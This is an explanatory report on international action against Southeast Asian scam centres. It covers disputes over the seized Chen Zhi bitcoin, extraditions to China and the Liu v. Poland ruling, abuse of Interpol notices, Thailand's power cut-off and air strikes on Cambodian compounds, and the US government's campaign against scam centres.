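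On 10 March 2026, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the claim and order the government to provide an explanation. They also argue that prosecutors misidentified images, according to *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm MDF Law. Prosecutors replied that Chen lacks standing, meaning a sufficient legal interest in the coins to contest the case. This appears to conflict with their allegation that he held the keys, though a person can control property without having any right to it.

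The largest group of rival claimants has no connection with online scams. Victims of terrorism who have won American judgments against Iran argue that LuBian was an Iranian operation and that its coins should be used to pay their damages. According to *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin* (Setty, 2026), in March a federal court in Manhattan allowed hundreds of people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue this claim. Another group, with judgments of more than $671 million, joined the Brooklyn case in October (Tomlin, 2026, *9/11 victims claim bitcoins seized from Chinese-Iranian mining pool*). Prosecutors say the coins have "only the most tenuous of connections" to any Iranian entity. Their complaint places some of LuBian's mining in Iran but also alleges that some of the money came from elsewhere.

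Scam victims usually apply for their money after a court has ordered forfeiture, so they may have to wait for all these disputes to end. The $18 million that the Brooklyn network allegedly moved is about 0.2% of the coins' current value, so most of the people whose losses supposedly paid for the bitcoin are probably still unidentified. Many of them live outside the United States.

China might eventually make its own claim. In a separate case, Tianjin prosecutors have asked a court there to confiscate 61,896 bitcoin held in Britain, and possible claimants have six months to come forward, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026). A British court has left their ownership undecided.

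### The suspect who came from the Netherlands

The United States did gain custody of Zheng Zhao, a 44-year-old Chinese national whom the Netherlands extradited for his alleged part in a scheme run from Cambodian scam centres. He appeared in a federal court in California on 23 October 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026), Zhao helped arrange for a bank in the Bahamas to convert victims' money into Tether and send it to a wallet controlled in Cambodia. The sum and the number of American victims match those in the case of Jingliang Su, the convicted launderer, so the schemes are almost certainly the same.

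The Netherlands and the United States have had an extradition treaty since the 1980s. It obliges each country to hand over suspects when the conditions are met, so the United States did not depend on political goodwill. Under Dutch law, a district court rules on the request, the Supreme Court hears appeals on points of law, and the suspect can challenge the justice minister's final decision in court. A suspect may agree to a shorter procedure instead. The rule of specialty also applies.

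The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Chen had advised two prime ministers of the country where he was arrested, while Zhao was an alleged launderer in a country with no known interest in protecting him.

### What a hearing could have tested

A judge could first have asked whether Chen was still a Chinese citizen. China does not recognise dual nationality, and under Article 9 of its Nationality Law a citizen who settles abroad and freely takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. Chen had also held Cypriot, Vanuatuan and St Lucian citizenship, according to the American indictment. China may well have been able to try him anyway, because its citizens were among the alleged victims. But his nationality affected which countries could help him, and Cambodia decided the matter without a public argument.

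The judge could also have examined the risk of torture or execution. Cambodia's constitution bans the death penalty, and countries with such a ban often demand a promise that the suspect will not be executed. By July, after Chen had left Cambodia, the list of suspected offences had come to include intentional injury. If this was an extradition and the original request did not mention that offence, China should need Cambodia's consent to try him for it under the rule of specialty. Neither government has published the request, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cambodia gave that consent or asked for any promise.

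A hearing would have taken months, and a man accused of keeping ledgers of bribes might have used the time to bribe his way out. Cambodian courts are also not known for ruling against the government, so the hearing might have been a formality. Even so, the ministry would have had to name an offence and defend the request in front of Chen's lawyers. Without a hearing, a government could revoke a critic's citizenship, arrest them and fly them abroad in the same way, and the public would have little to check except the word of the two governments.

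## Fraud suspects sent to China, and the courts that refused

Chen Zhi is the best-known of the fraud suspects whom other countries have sent to China. In June 2026 an official of China's Ministry of Public Security put the total at 58,000, according to *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Most seem to have come from Southeast Asia, where police forces arrange the returns among themselves. In Europe, judges decide whether to send suspects to China, and in recent years they have refused nearly every request.

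### The mass returns and China's case for them

Cambodia alone had sent back more than 20,000 suspects by mid-June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Key member of telecom fraud syndicate repatriated to China from Cambodia* (2026). In September the ministry said that cooperation with Cambodia, Laos, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and other countries had led to more than 20,000 returns that year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). These totals overlap, so they cannot be added.

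The ministry calls everyone it brings back a suspect, though some of them were probably captives. Its announcements describe joint police operations and don't mention any court hearing in the country of arrest. Most of the returns were therefore probably deportations, which require no evidence of fraud.

China mainly argues that it is protecting its own people, and it has considerable evidence for this. In one case, police in Jilin province traced a ring that sold fake investments to elderly people through its own apps and allegedly handled more than 6 billion yuan ($888 million). They arrested 101 suspects in China, and police in Laos, Singapore and Cambodia caught another 156. Chinese criminal law also covers serious crimes that foreigners commit abroad against Chinese citizens, if the act is a crime where it took place. In its announcements about these cases, the ministry justifies the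 returns by the harm to Chinese victims and does not cite AI.

The ministry also says the campaign is working. Reported telecom fraud cases fell year on year in each of the eight months from October 2025. But the government was also blocking 64,000 apps and running public warnings, so the return of suspects may explain only part of the fall. Gangs may have switched to victims in other countries, which would reduce fraud in China but not elsewhere.

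Other governments have cooperated with China. Police from China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates arrested 276 suspects in their first joint operation in 2026. In September China launched an intergovernmental alliance against telecom and online fraud with 46 founding members.

### She Zhijiang and the Kokang families

Thailand's extradition of She Zhijiang took much longer than Cambodia's handover of Chen. She Zhijiang, a Chinese-born businessman, built Shwe Kokko, a town on Myanmar's border with Thailand that became known for scam compounds. Like Chen, he had acquired Cambodian citizenship, but unlike Chen, he could challenge his extradition in court. He did so for about three years after Thai police arrested him in Bangkok in 2022. An appeals court ruled against him in November 2025, and Thailand sent him to China within days.

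China has also tried the families who ran Kokang, a mainly Chinese-speaking region of northern Myanmar on the Chinese border. They controlled militias allied with Myanmar's army and rented protected sites to scam gangs. Rebel forces drove them out in an offensive that began in late 2023, and Myanmar's authorities handed several of their leaders to China. In early 2026 China executed 11 people from the Ming family's group and four from the Bai family's.

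The Wei family, another of the "four families" referred to in The Star's *China sentences three more Myanmar crime bosses to death* (2026), came to trial later. In October 2026 two courts in Fujian province sentenced three members of its group to death, three to life imprisonment and 55 to terms ranging from three years and three months to 24 years. According to Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026), the courts found that the group's gambling and fraud involved 12.2 billion yuan ($1.8 billion). They also held the group responsible for killing four Chinese citizens, two of them while punishing disobedient scam workers.

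The killings make these cases about much more than fraud, and they support China's argument because the victims of the violence were also Chinese. However, Xinhua reports only the courts' findings, not the defence's arguments. These are first-instance verdicts, and China's Supreme People's Court must approve any death sentence before an execution.

The state newspaper Global Times presents the verdicts as a model. *Chinese courts sentence three Myanmar-based Wei family crime group members to death* (Shen, 2026) cites an expert who sees them as proof that China's criminal law reaches beyond its borders. The death sentences also make extradition from Europe harder. Polish law, for example, forbids extradition if the person risks a death sentence.

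### Liu v. Poland

The most important European ruling on extradition to China, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Liu v. Poland* (2022), concerned an ordinary fraud suspect. Hung Tao Liu, a Taiwanese man, was a suspect in a Chinese and Spanish investigation of a telecom fraud syndicate. In December 2016 Interpol issued a Red Notice, an alert asking police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest him. It described him as the syndicate's suspected deputy head. Polish police arrested him in August 2017, and China requested his extradition a few weeks later.

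A Warsaw court asked China how it would treat Liu. The criminal investigations department of the Ministry of Public Security replied that he would go to the Boluo Detention Centre in Guangdong province, where prosecutors supervised the staff and his rights would be respected. It cited a 2012 visit by journalists to a detention centre in Beijing as evidence of openness. The Warsaw court approved the extradition in February 2018, and an appeal court agreed in July. Both courts held that reports of torture described China in general and did not show that Liu himself would be tortured.

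Liu then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which ordered Poland not to extradite him while it considered the case. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman treatment, but someone using it to resist extradition normally has to show a personal risk, for instance because of their politics or religion. The court makes an exception only when violence in the destination is so widespread that anyone sent there would be in danger.

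In October 2022 seven judges unanimously applied this exception to China's detention system. They relied on the following evidence:

- The UN Committee against Torture reported "routine and widespread" torture of suspects in police custody in 2008. In 2016 it said the practice was still deeply entrenched.
- Amnesty International interviewed 37 Chinese lawyers for a 2015 report, and 16 of them described clients' accounts of torture.
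- Human Rights Watch found in 2015 that most suspects who complained of torture had been accused of common crimes such as theft. Its interviewees said that torture was particularly severe in large organised crime cases.
- The US State Department and Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedoms, also reported abuse in detention.

The Human Rights Watch finding matters most for Liu, because a fraud syndicate is just the sort of large organised crime case it describes.

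China's secrecy was another reason the judges gave Liu the benefit of the doubt. China treats statistics on torture as state secrets, does not let UN experts investigate without an invitation, and does not let individuals complain to the UN committee. The judges were not persuaded by China's promises either, since the centre that journalists had visited was more than 2,000 kilometres from Boluo. Poland had never asked for formal diplomatic assurances.

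The ruling's main weakness is the age of its evidence. The UN expert on torture had last visited China in 2005, and only the Freedom House report was recent. None of the reports measured what share of detainees are tortured, so the Polish courts reasonably said that abuse in some cases does not prove abuse in every case. But Liu only had to show a real risk of torture, not that it was more likely than not. It would also be unreasonable to require a detainee to produce figures that the government keeps secret. The Strasbourg court's answer seems better, and China could change the result by opening its detention centres to inspection.

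The judges also found that Poland had violated Liu's right to liberty. A state may detain someone for extradition only while it pursues the case with due diligence. The judges accepted the first year, but the last appeal did not end until October 2020. Poland blamed the order from Strasbourg, but the judges replied that the order stopped the extradition and did not require Poland to keep Liu in jail. By the time they ruled, he had spent more than five years in custody. They awarded him €6,000 for the violation and €12,600 in legal costs.

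### What European courts have done since

Liu's lawyer, Marcin Górski, told VOA that his client was neither an activist nor a member of a religious or ethnic minority. The court's reasoning therefore protects almost anyone China wants to imprison, including people who did run scams.

The judgment binds only Poland, but other countries follow it because they would probably lose a similar case in Strasbourg. Italy's highest court was the first to apply it. In March 2023 it overturned an extradition that a lower court had approved, holding that the failings in Chinese prisons were systemic and so affected other suspects too. In 2015 the same court had allowed the extradition of a man accused of fraud, partly because Italy had signed an extradition treaty with China.

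*Judicial precedents*, a database kept by the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, which opposes forced returns to China, collects these rulings. It runs to early 2024 and reports that courts in Europe have refused every known Chinese request that reached them after *Liu*. In the one known extradition since that ruling, the person agreed to go. CEIAS's *Navigating Extraditions to China* (2023) separately counted four refusals, two pending cases and one approval for 2023. The approval may well be the same uncontested case.

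*Liu* probably sped up a change that had already begun. According to Safeguard Defenders, European courts approved almost all Chinese requests before 2019. That year Sweden's Supreme Court refused to extradite a man who was third on China's list of most wanted fugitives, and most courts have refused since then.

Spanish prosecutors tried to get around the ruling by asking China to promise that a suspect would not be held before trial, but China gave no legally valid promise. The court refused extradition in 2024 for lack of dual criminality, so it never decided whether such a promise would have been enough.

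Courts outside Europe are less predictable. A later version of Safeguard Defenders' *Judicial precedents* records that Brazil's top court refused to extradite Tan Zhifeng in 2024 because of the death penalty. The decision was reversed in 2025 after the court received information about reforms in China. A refusal protects a person only in the country that made it. Coda Story describes a Chinese businesswoman whom Italy detained on a Red Notice and later freed, but who could still be arrested if she travelled elsewhere.

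European courts have therefore had very little effect on the size of China's campaign. Safeguard Defenders' database covers about 400 people since 2014, less than 1% of the 58,000 suspects whom other countries have handed over.

### China or Taiwan?

Liu's case was also part of an older dispute between China and Taiwan. Fraud gangs that call people in mainland China from third countries have often employed Taiwanese. China regards Taiwan as its territory and asks for these suspects to be sent to it, while Taiwan wants to try its own citizens. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan, which gives China an advantage. In April 2016, for example, Kenya deported 45 Taiwanese to China, including some whom a Kenyan court had just acquitted.

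Spain arrested more than 200 Taiwanese later in 2016 and approved their extradition to China. Its courts considered the evidence of torture too general, and Poland's government later cited their decisions in arguing against Liu. Liu's alleged accomplices, accused in the same investigation, were sent to China, but he was not.

In 2020 the Czech Constitutional Court, unlike Spain's judges, blocked the extradition to China of eight Taiwanese men wanted for fraud. China had promised to treat them well, but the authority that made the promise had no power under Chinese law to make it. Chinese law also provided no basis for the promised monitoring visits.

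China has the stronger claim if trials should be held near the victims and the evidence. It can also cite the 20 suspects Malaysia sent to Taiwan in 2016, whom police there released on arrival for lack of evidence. But a trial in Taiwan would avoid the risk of torture in Chinese detention, and China could send the evidence there. After the *Liu* ruling, Taiwan's Ministry of Justice asked Poland to let it bring Liu home, according to Wu and Chin (2022). Sending suspects to Taiwan would be sensible in most such cases, but it depends on cooperation between two governments that barely speak to each other.

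The Strasbourg judges did not decide whether being Taiwanese put Liu at greater risk. Their finding about Chinese prisons was enough.

### When the accused is also a critic

China's interest in some fugitives is political as well as criminal. According to Infobae (2021), Chinese authorities accused Li, a Swedish citizen who had left China in 2012, of fraud, and he was arrested in Poland. Li follows Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. A Warsaw court finally refused to extradite him, partly because his beliefs put him at risk, but it did not rule that the fraud accusation was false.

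In a clearer case from France, China accused a man of money laundering, but Chinese police told him in recorded conversations that they wanted him as a witness against a disgraced former deputy minister. The charge may have been only a pretext to get him to China. A court in Bordeaux refused to extradite him in 2021.

A government with political motives can also be pursuing someone for a real crime. Sweden refused to extradite Qiao Jianjun to China, where its Supreme Court found he faced a real risk of political persecution. Sweden later extradited him to the United States to face fraud charges, and the United States eventually deported him to China.

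Rights groups believe such cases are common. The Human Rights Foundation lists fraud, terrorism and extremism among the broad charges governments use to disguise repression. Safeguard Defenders says China relied on economic charges because they made courts less suspicious. That is plausible, but it is the group's interpretation, and its staff also testify for people fighting extradition.

None of the published counts shows how often this happens:

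- **Safeguard Defenders** counts people whom China has tried to extradite, mainly from Europe. It does not separate genuine charges from invented ones.
- **Freedom House** counts incidents of transnational repression, meaning governments' pursuit of their critics abroad. According to the blog Red Notice Monitor, it misses secret alerts, unexplained visa refusals and bank account closures.
- **The European Parliament** reported that ten governments, including China's, were behind nearly 80% of known cases, according to the Human Rights Defenders blog. This ranks governments but says nothing about the charges they used.

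Known cases are also a poor sample. Critics are more likely than ordinary suspects to have lawyers and campaigners who publicise their cases, which makes the problem look more common. But people who give in to pressure to return never reach a court. Human Rights Watch (2018) found that Chinese authorities pressed the relatives of people named in Red Notices to get those people to return. In a Cypriot case, police in China arrested three relatives of a couple while a court was still considering the husband's extradition, and a fourth relative disappeared.

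China appears to sometimes use fraud and other economic charges to pursue critics, but nobody knows how often. The documented cases mostly involve people accused of business crimes rather than workers taken from scam compounds. Critics could also be among the 58,000, but outsiders have no way to check.

### How Interpol notices work, and how well it polices them

Each of Interpol's 196 member countries has a national bureau, usually part of its police. A bureau can ask Interpol to issue a notice to all members or send its own alert, called a diffusion, directly to the countries it chooses, as Freedom for Eurasia explains. Each country decides how to respond to a Red Notice, which is not an international arrest warrant but can still get someone arrested at an airport.

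Interpol's constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character (Article 3) and requires the organisation to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Article 2). A task force checks requests against these rules and can hide a notice while it investigates, according to Interpol's *Compliance and review*. People can also complain to a separate commission. The European Criminal Bar Association criticises the commission for having no clear deadlines for replies, which lets a government delay its answer and keep a bad notice in force (ECBA, 2026).

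A false fraud charge can get past Interpol's reviewers as easily as it passes a dual criminality check. To catch it, they would have to find out who the person is, and they have little time to do so. The review task force has 45 people, according to Red Notice Monitor. *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that Interpol issued 19,568 Red Notices in 2025, nearly double the number in 2015. That is about 435 per reviewer, or roughly two every working day, not counting diffusions or older notices.

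In 2024 Interpol refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, up 54% from 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis reports that 194 broke Article 3 (political or similar grounds), 111 broke Article 2 and 2,157 failed for other reasons, such as missing information. Interpol issued 15,548 Red Notices that year, about 80 for every request it blocked under Article 3. This could mean that abuse is rare or that reviewers miss most of it. The figures leave out decisions by the complaints commission.

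Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist whom China accused of terrorism, at Casablanca airport in July 2021. Interpol cancelled his Red Notice within a month, but Morocco's top court still approved his extradition that December. Morocco never sent him to China, but he spent 43 months in jail (Tatlow, 2026, *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*). Morocco made the decision to keep him there, so better checks at Interpol alone would not have freed him.

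Outsiders cannot easily tell which governments abuse Interpol's Red Notice system most. A British parliamentary committee named China, Russia and Turkey as abusers in 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *Interpol Red Notices and transnational repression*. Leaked files showed that Russia, Peru and Tajikistan had the most Red Notices in force in September 2024, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026). But a country may have many notices simply because it has many fugitives. China told the ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that it strictly abides by international law.

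Interpol refuses to publish how many notices each country has requested, citing its data rules. It also keeps secret which members it has penalised for misuse, saying that publicity could harm police cooperation. The second reason has some merit, but the first is much weaker because the totals would not identify anyone.

Interpol's members voted unanimously on 1 December 2026 to make the Silver Notice permanent (Interpol, 2026). The notice lets countries ask each other for information about assets linked to crimes such as fraud, which could help victims recover money sent abroad. But Ben Keith, a lawyer who handles Interpol cases, told Tatlow that the notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is harder to remove, and that banks may freeze or close a person's accounts because of it. Interpol has been testing the notice since January 2025, so it should already know how many requests it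 refused and how long removals took. Publishing those figures would help show whether Keith is right.

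## Thailand's air strikes on scam compounds in Cambodia

Extradition and Interpol notices work only if another government cooperates, but Thailand has also acted alone against scam compounds across its borders. In February 2025 it cut off power, fuel and internet to scam areas in Myanmar, and in December 2025 it bombed compounds in Cambodia during a border war.

### The cut-off in Myanmar

Thailand's National Security Council decided on 4 February 2025 to cut power to scam centres in Myanmar. The next morning the state electricity company stopped supplying five places across the border, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Thailand also cut telecoms links and banned exports of 11 products, including fuel, generators and mobile phones. A state is generally free to stop selling its own electricity, so Thailand did not need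 Myanmar's consent. The interior minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, cited a contract clause that allowed cancellation on national security grounds, according to Brunwasser, in *Final crackdown?* The lost sales were worth about 600 million baht ($17.8 million) a year, an amount the defence minister estimated Thailand lost to scams every eight days.

The cut-off also hurt people uninvolved in scams. It disrupted hospitals in Myawaddy, the main town affected, and more than 20 fuel stations there ran dry within a day, according to The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025). The scam operators were better prepared, and generators restored the lights the same day in Shwe Kokko, the town that She Zhijiang built.

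A Thai security source said the aim was to make Myanmar act against the gangs, according to The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025). This seemed to work for a few weeks. The militias controlling the area released hundreds of workers, and by late February more than 7,000 others were waiting to go home.

Reported online crime in Thailand fell too. Khaosod English's *Thai Scam Cases Drop 20% But 10,000+ Scammers Still Active* (2025) gives 31,159 cases for January and 25,487 for the period from 5 February to 17 March. Officials called this a drop of about 20%, but the second period was ten days longer. Cases per day fell from about 1,005 to 622, or 38%. The Nation's *Call centre scams significantly decrease a month after Thailand cuts power* (2025) reports that officials announced a 67% fall in call-centre fraud, while a police report covering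 a slightly different period put the fall at about 30%. The power cut-off probably reduced fraud for a while, although Thailand was tightening other rules at the same time.

The gains did not last, and by October 2025 the Myanmar compounds were expanding fast, according to AFP's *Myanmar scam centres using Musk's Starlink booming despite crackdown* (2025). Frontline, the American documentary programme, reports that the research group C4ADS used satellite images to identify new construction at 14 of 21 compounds. Operators had replaced Thai internet with Starlink satellite dishes, and AFP photographed nearly 80 of them on one roof.

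### The border war and the sites hit

Thailand and Cambodia have long disputed parts of their border. They fought for five days in July 2025 and signed a peace accord in October. Thailand suspended the accord in November after a landmine injured four of its soldiers. Fighting resumed on 7 December, and each side blamed the other. The Thai military said Cambodian forces fired first and killed at least one Thai soldier, according to Bloomberg's *Thai F-16s Hit Cambodia in Blow to Trump-Backed Peace Plan* (2025). Thai F-16s began bombing on 8 December.

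CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*, an analysis from the Washington think tank, counts at least six casino and hotel complexes with known links to scams among the targets. These are the best-documented sites:

| Site | Linked to | Scam link known before the strikes | Thailand's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Smach Resort | Senator Ly Yong Phat | US sanctions in 2024 over forced labour | Base for Cambodian attacks |
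| Royal Hill, O'Smach | Lim Heng, a tycoon | On a Global Initiative list in May 2025 | Drone and sniper attacks |
| Casino compound in Pursat province | Try Pheap, a tycoon | US government report of cryptocurrency scams in September 2025 | Military use |
| Poipet, bombed on 18 December | Not established | Town known for scam centres | Rocket depots |

The first strikes on O'Smach killed a Cambodian security guard. A witness told the Cambodian news outlet VOD that two other people were injured, while CSIS reports at least five wounded, including Chinese and Myanmar nationals. Nobody has published a casualty count for all the scam sites. For the war as a whole, Cambodia reported 20 civilians killed and 79 injured by 22 December, and Thailand reported one killed and five injured by 15 December. Human Rights Watch (2025) could not corroborate either government's figures.

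Many foreign workers could not leave during the bombing. VOD's *Scam Compounds Hit in Cambodia–Thailand Border Conflict* cites local workers who estimated that at least 2,000 foreigners were inside the O'Smach compounds and that the gangs held them there until about 10 December. CSIS cites witnesses who said that bosses kept people working while explosions shook the building. But the Thai military said that about 20,000 alleged scammers escaped just before the missiles hit, according to Malay Mail (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since O'Smach had many buildings. A man from Madagascar, who said he had been trafficked, told Reuters' *Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026) that the bombing prompted his captors to return his passport, but that they let him go only a few days after it began.

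### Thailand's two justifications

The army first justified the strikes on military grounds. Its deputy spokesman, Colonel Richa Suksuwanon, said on 17 December that Thailand had verified every target as a base for attacks, with drone command posts or weapons stores. He added that it had not attacked casinos where it had no proof of military use, according to The Nation's *Thai military hits casinos allegedly used as bases for Cambodian attacks* (2025).

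That same week the Second Army Area Command, which was fighting in four border provinces, described the strikes as a "war against the scam army". According to The Star's *Thailand says Cambodia border fight is also a war on scammers*, the command called transnational criminal networks "the true adversary" and claimed to have neutralised at least six scam-related sites. In its statements, the army mentioned drones, weapons and organised crime but did not cite AI as a reason for the strikes.

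*Beyond the Fighting*, an analysis of the conflict by a specialist on Cambodian politics, notes that this second explanation came ten days into the fighting and coincided with a visit by the Chinese official in charge of combating scams. It concludes that scams did not cause the war, and the timing supports that conclusion.

Cambodia's information ministry said the buildings were hotels and casinos that served neither scammers nor soldiers, and its defence ministry accused Thailand of "repeated war crimes", according to Macao News. The denial about scams is not credible, though the denial about soldiers is harder to judge. Reuters journalists who visited Royal Hill found rooms made to look like foreign police stations and scripts for love scams. Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* later described a lease under which the casino rented three buildings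 to a Chinese tenant for $200,000 a month.

### Can fraud justify force?

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other's territory. Without the other state's consent, the two accepted exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council, which Thailand did not have, and self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51. The Nation reports that the Thai air force said its December strikes complied with the right of self-defence.

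Fraud is not an armed attack, however much money is stolen. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and stealing money by phone involves no force. Some governments, including the US government, claim a right to strike armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Cambodia may well be unwilling or unable to stop scam gangs, but even this disputed doctrine requires the group to have carried out or threatened an armed attack. The "war against the scam army" therefore gives Thailand no legal ground for bombing Cambodia.

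Thailand's self-defence claim is much stronger if Cambodian troops fired first. Thailand could then lawfully use the force needed to stop the attack, and could hit a scam compound if destroying it served that purpose. It could not use force to punish Cambodia for tolerating fraud. No independent party has established who started the December fighting.

### Was a scam compound a military target?

Even in a lawful war, each target must also be lawful. The standard definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Thailand has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the definition as reflecting rules that bind every state. Under it, an object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must bring a definite military advantage at the time.

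A casino can meet both conditions while soldiers are launching drones from it, but not merely because it earns money from fraud, even if some of the profit reaches the army. The United States takes a wider view than most states and would allow attacks on some property that sustains an enemy's war effort. The Second Army's statement that it was cutting "logistical and operational lifelines" comes close to that wider view.

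The word "army" also blurs who may be attacked. Fighters are lawful targets, but scam workers, including those who chose the work, are civilians and may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Police can arrest them for fraud, but committing fraud does not remove that protection.

There is little evidence that the compounds were used for military purposes. CSIS found no independent confirmation of either side's account, though it cites analysts who consider military use plausible because compounds are often the most solid buildings in the area and their owners depend on the state's protection. Thailand has held the O'Smach sites since December and has invited journalists to see them several times. Reuters' accounts of its visits describe scam scripts, leases and fake police stations, but no weapons or drone equipment. Cambodian troops could have taken such things with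 them, but Thailand has had ample opportunity to show evidence of military use and has mostly shown evidence of fraud.

The legality of the strikes also depends on the risk to the people inside. Human Rights Watch says an attacker must take feasible precautions, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the military gain. A warning does little for captives, so the attacker has to count them in the expected harm. Thailand said some of the casinos it hit were "deserted", which is hard to reconcile with the accounts of VOD's witnesses. The one confirmed death at O'Smach suggests that the strikes were fairly precise, or that the workers were lucky. An expert cited in NZCity's *Thailand's bombing of Cambodian casinos could be putting trafficking victims at risk* said the attacks might be war crimes. That would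 be hard to prove without knowing what Thai commanders knew about the people inside.

No outside body checked the targets beforehand, and review afterwards is unlikely. Cambodia belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court can hear cases about war crimes on Cambodian territory even though Thailand is not a member. But some of the land is disputed, and any case would also raise questions about how Cambodia used the buildings.

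### The ceasefire and the occupied compounds

The war ended with a joint statement on 27 December, published in the Thai government's *Thailand and Cambodia Sign Joint Statement Agreeing to Immediate Ceasefire*. Point 10 commits both countries to an existing police action plan against transnational crime, including cyber scams and human trafficking, and in the same sentence to "promoting responsible and accurate information" that contributes to good neighbourly relations. Combining the two is a risk for journalists, because Cambodia has arrested reporters and Thailand's computer crime law already covers fake news. In 2024 a representative of Royal Hill's owner filed a legal complaint against two publishers whose outlets had reported that foreigners were confined there. One of the publishers told Reuters that he had removed an accurate article to settle the case.

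Point 2 required troops to stay where they were, and point 3 left the border undecided, so Thailand could keep O'Smach for now. Its troops were still there in September 2026. Agence Kampuchea Presse, the Cambodian state news agency, reported in August that Thai barbed wire, trenches and shipping containers there kept 366 civilians from returning home, by the defence ministry's count (*ASEAN Observer Team Inspects Unlawful Thai Military Positions in Oddar Meanchey Province*, 2026). Observers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, can inspect such places but cannot order anyone to leave. When they visited the O'Smach area in April with an escort of Cambodian soldiers, Thailand responded by moving armoured vehicles to the border, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Fraud Becomes Frontline*.

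The occupation also complicates the criminal investigation. A Cambodian minister told Reuters that Thailand should return the sites so that Cambodia could investigate the alleged fraud, but Cambodia has weakened this argument by continuing to call Royal Hill a hotel. Meanwhile, Thai police are investigating, and a court has sentenced one Thai national, a low-level worker, to five years in prison for scamming there.

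### Did the strikes reduce fraud?

The strikes shut down several large compounds. Reuters reported in February 2026 that more than 100,000 people had left compounds across Cambodia, but it attributed this to both the strikes and a Cambodian crackdown. No published figures separate the two effects or show that the bombing reduced victims' losses.

There is better evidence that the work moved. Taxi drivers told VOD that they had taken workers from O'Smach to Phnom Penh, Mondulkiri province and towns on the Vietnamese border, including Bavet. The gangs watched the workers closely, so many were probably being transferred to other compounds. *Beyond the Fighting* notes that far more scam centres already operated near Vietnam than near Thailand, and predicted that the strikes would push crime towards safer areas. UNODC's regional representative told Reuters that gangs often regroup in smaller operations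 after raids. Bombing therefore seems to have had the same weakness as cutting the power, and it harmed people far more.

### Crime control as a reason for war

Calling the enemy criminals can make other governments less willing to object to a war. An expert quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Thailand–Cambodia Standoff Spills Over Into Border Casinos* said the compounds gave Thailand "a useful pretext" for aggression that the world would otherwise probably condemn. The Second Army made a similar point, suggesting that countries calling for a ceasefire had taken no concrete action against Thailand because of the scam problem. This was the army's own interpretation, and the United States had pressed both governments to stop. Still, if an army interprets inaction as approval, it has less reason to show restraint in future conflicts.

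Anutin, who had announced the power cuts as interior minister, was prime minister by December and faced an election in February. CSIS argues that the campaign also helped him at home by presenting him as a strong leader and deflecting criticism of Thai officials' own complicity. According to the American government's 2025 trafficking report, corrupt Thai officials have taken bribes to let traffickers move victims through the country to the compounds. If sheltering part of the scam industry justified war, other states could use the same argument against Thailand.

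In September 2026 Hun Manet told an anti-scam conference in Phnom Penh that no country should use scams as a pretext to attack or occupy another. A Thai foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the army had seized O'Smach because Cambodia used it as a military base, and had learned only later that it was a scam compound (Wong, 2026, *Cambodia accuses Thailand of using scam crackdowns as excuse for attacks*). The claim of late discovery is hard to believe, since the United States had publicly sanctioned the resort 15 months before the strikes. But the spokesperson did not cite fraud as a reason for the attack, and the ministry presumably knows that fraud would not be a lawful one.

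## The United States campaign against scam centres

Unlike Thailand, which used aircraft, the United States has mostly used prosecutors, sanctions and the companies whose services scam gangs rely on. Since late 2025 it has combined these in one campaign, and since August 2026 it has also been preparing to let private contractors hack the gangs.

### The Strike Force and the March order

Jeanine Pirro, the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia, launched the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025. It brought together her office, the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the FBI and the Secret Service. Karen Seifert, the prosecutor who directs it, told Congress in March 2026 that it had more than 150 staff, according to Greig.

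On 6 March 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*. The order instructs federal agencies and needed no vote in Congress. It promises a response that includes "law enforcement, diplomacy, and potential offensive actions", but neither defines offensive actions nor authorises any.

The order gives the military a small formal role. The Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon, was one of five cabinet members told to review the government's tools and write an action plan. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security lead the work of tracking and disrupting scammers, and the Secretary of War supports them. Cybersecurity firms were to contribute technical capabilities and intelligence. The order contains nothing resembling permission for air strikes, but it sets no limit on what the Pentagon's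 support may be.

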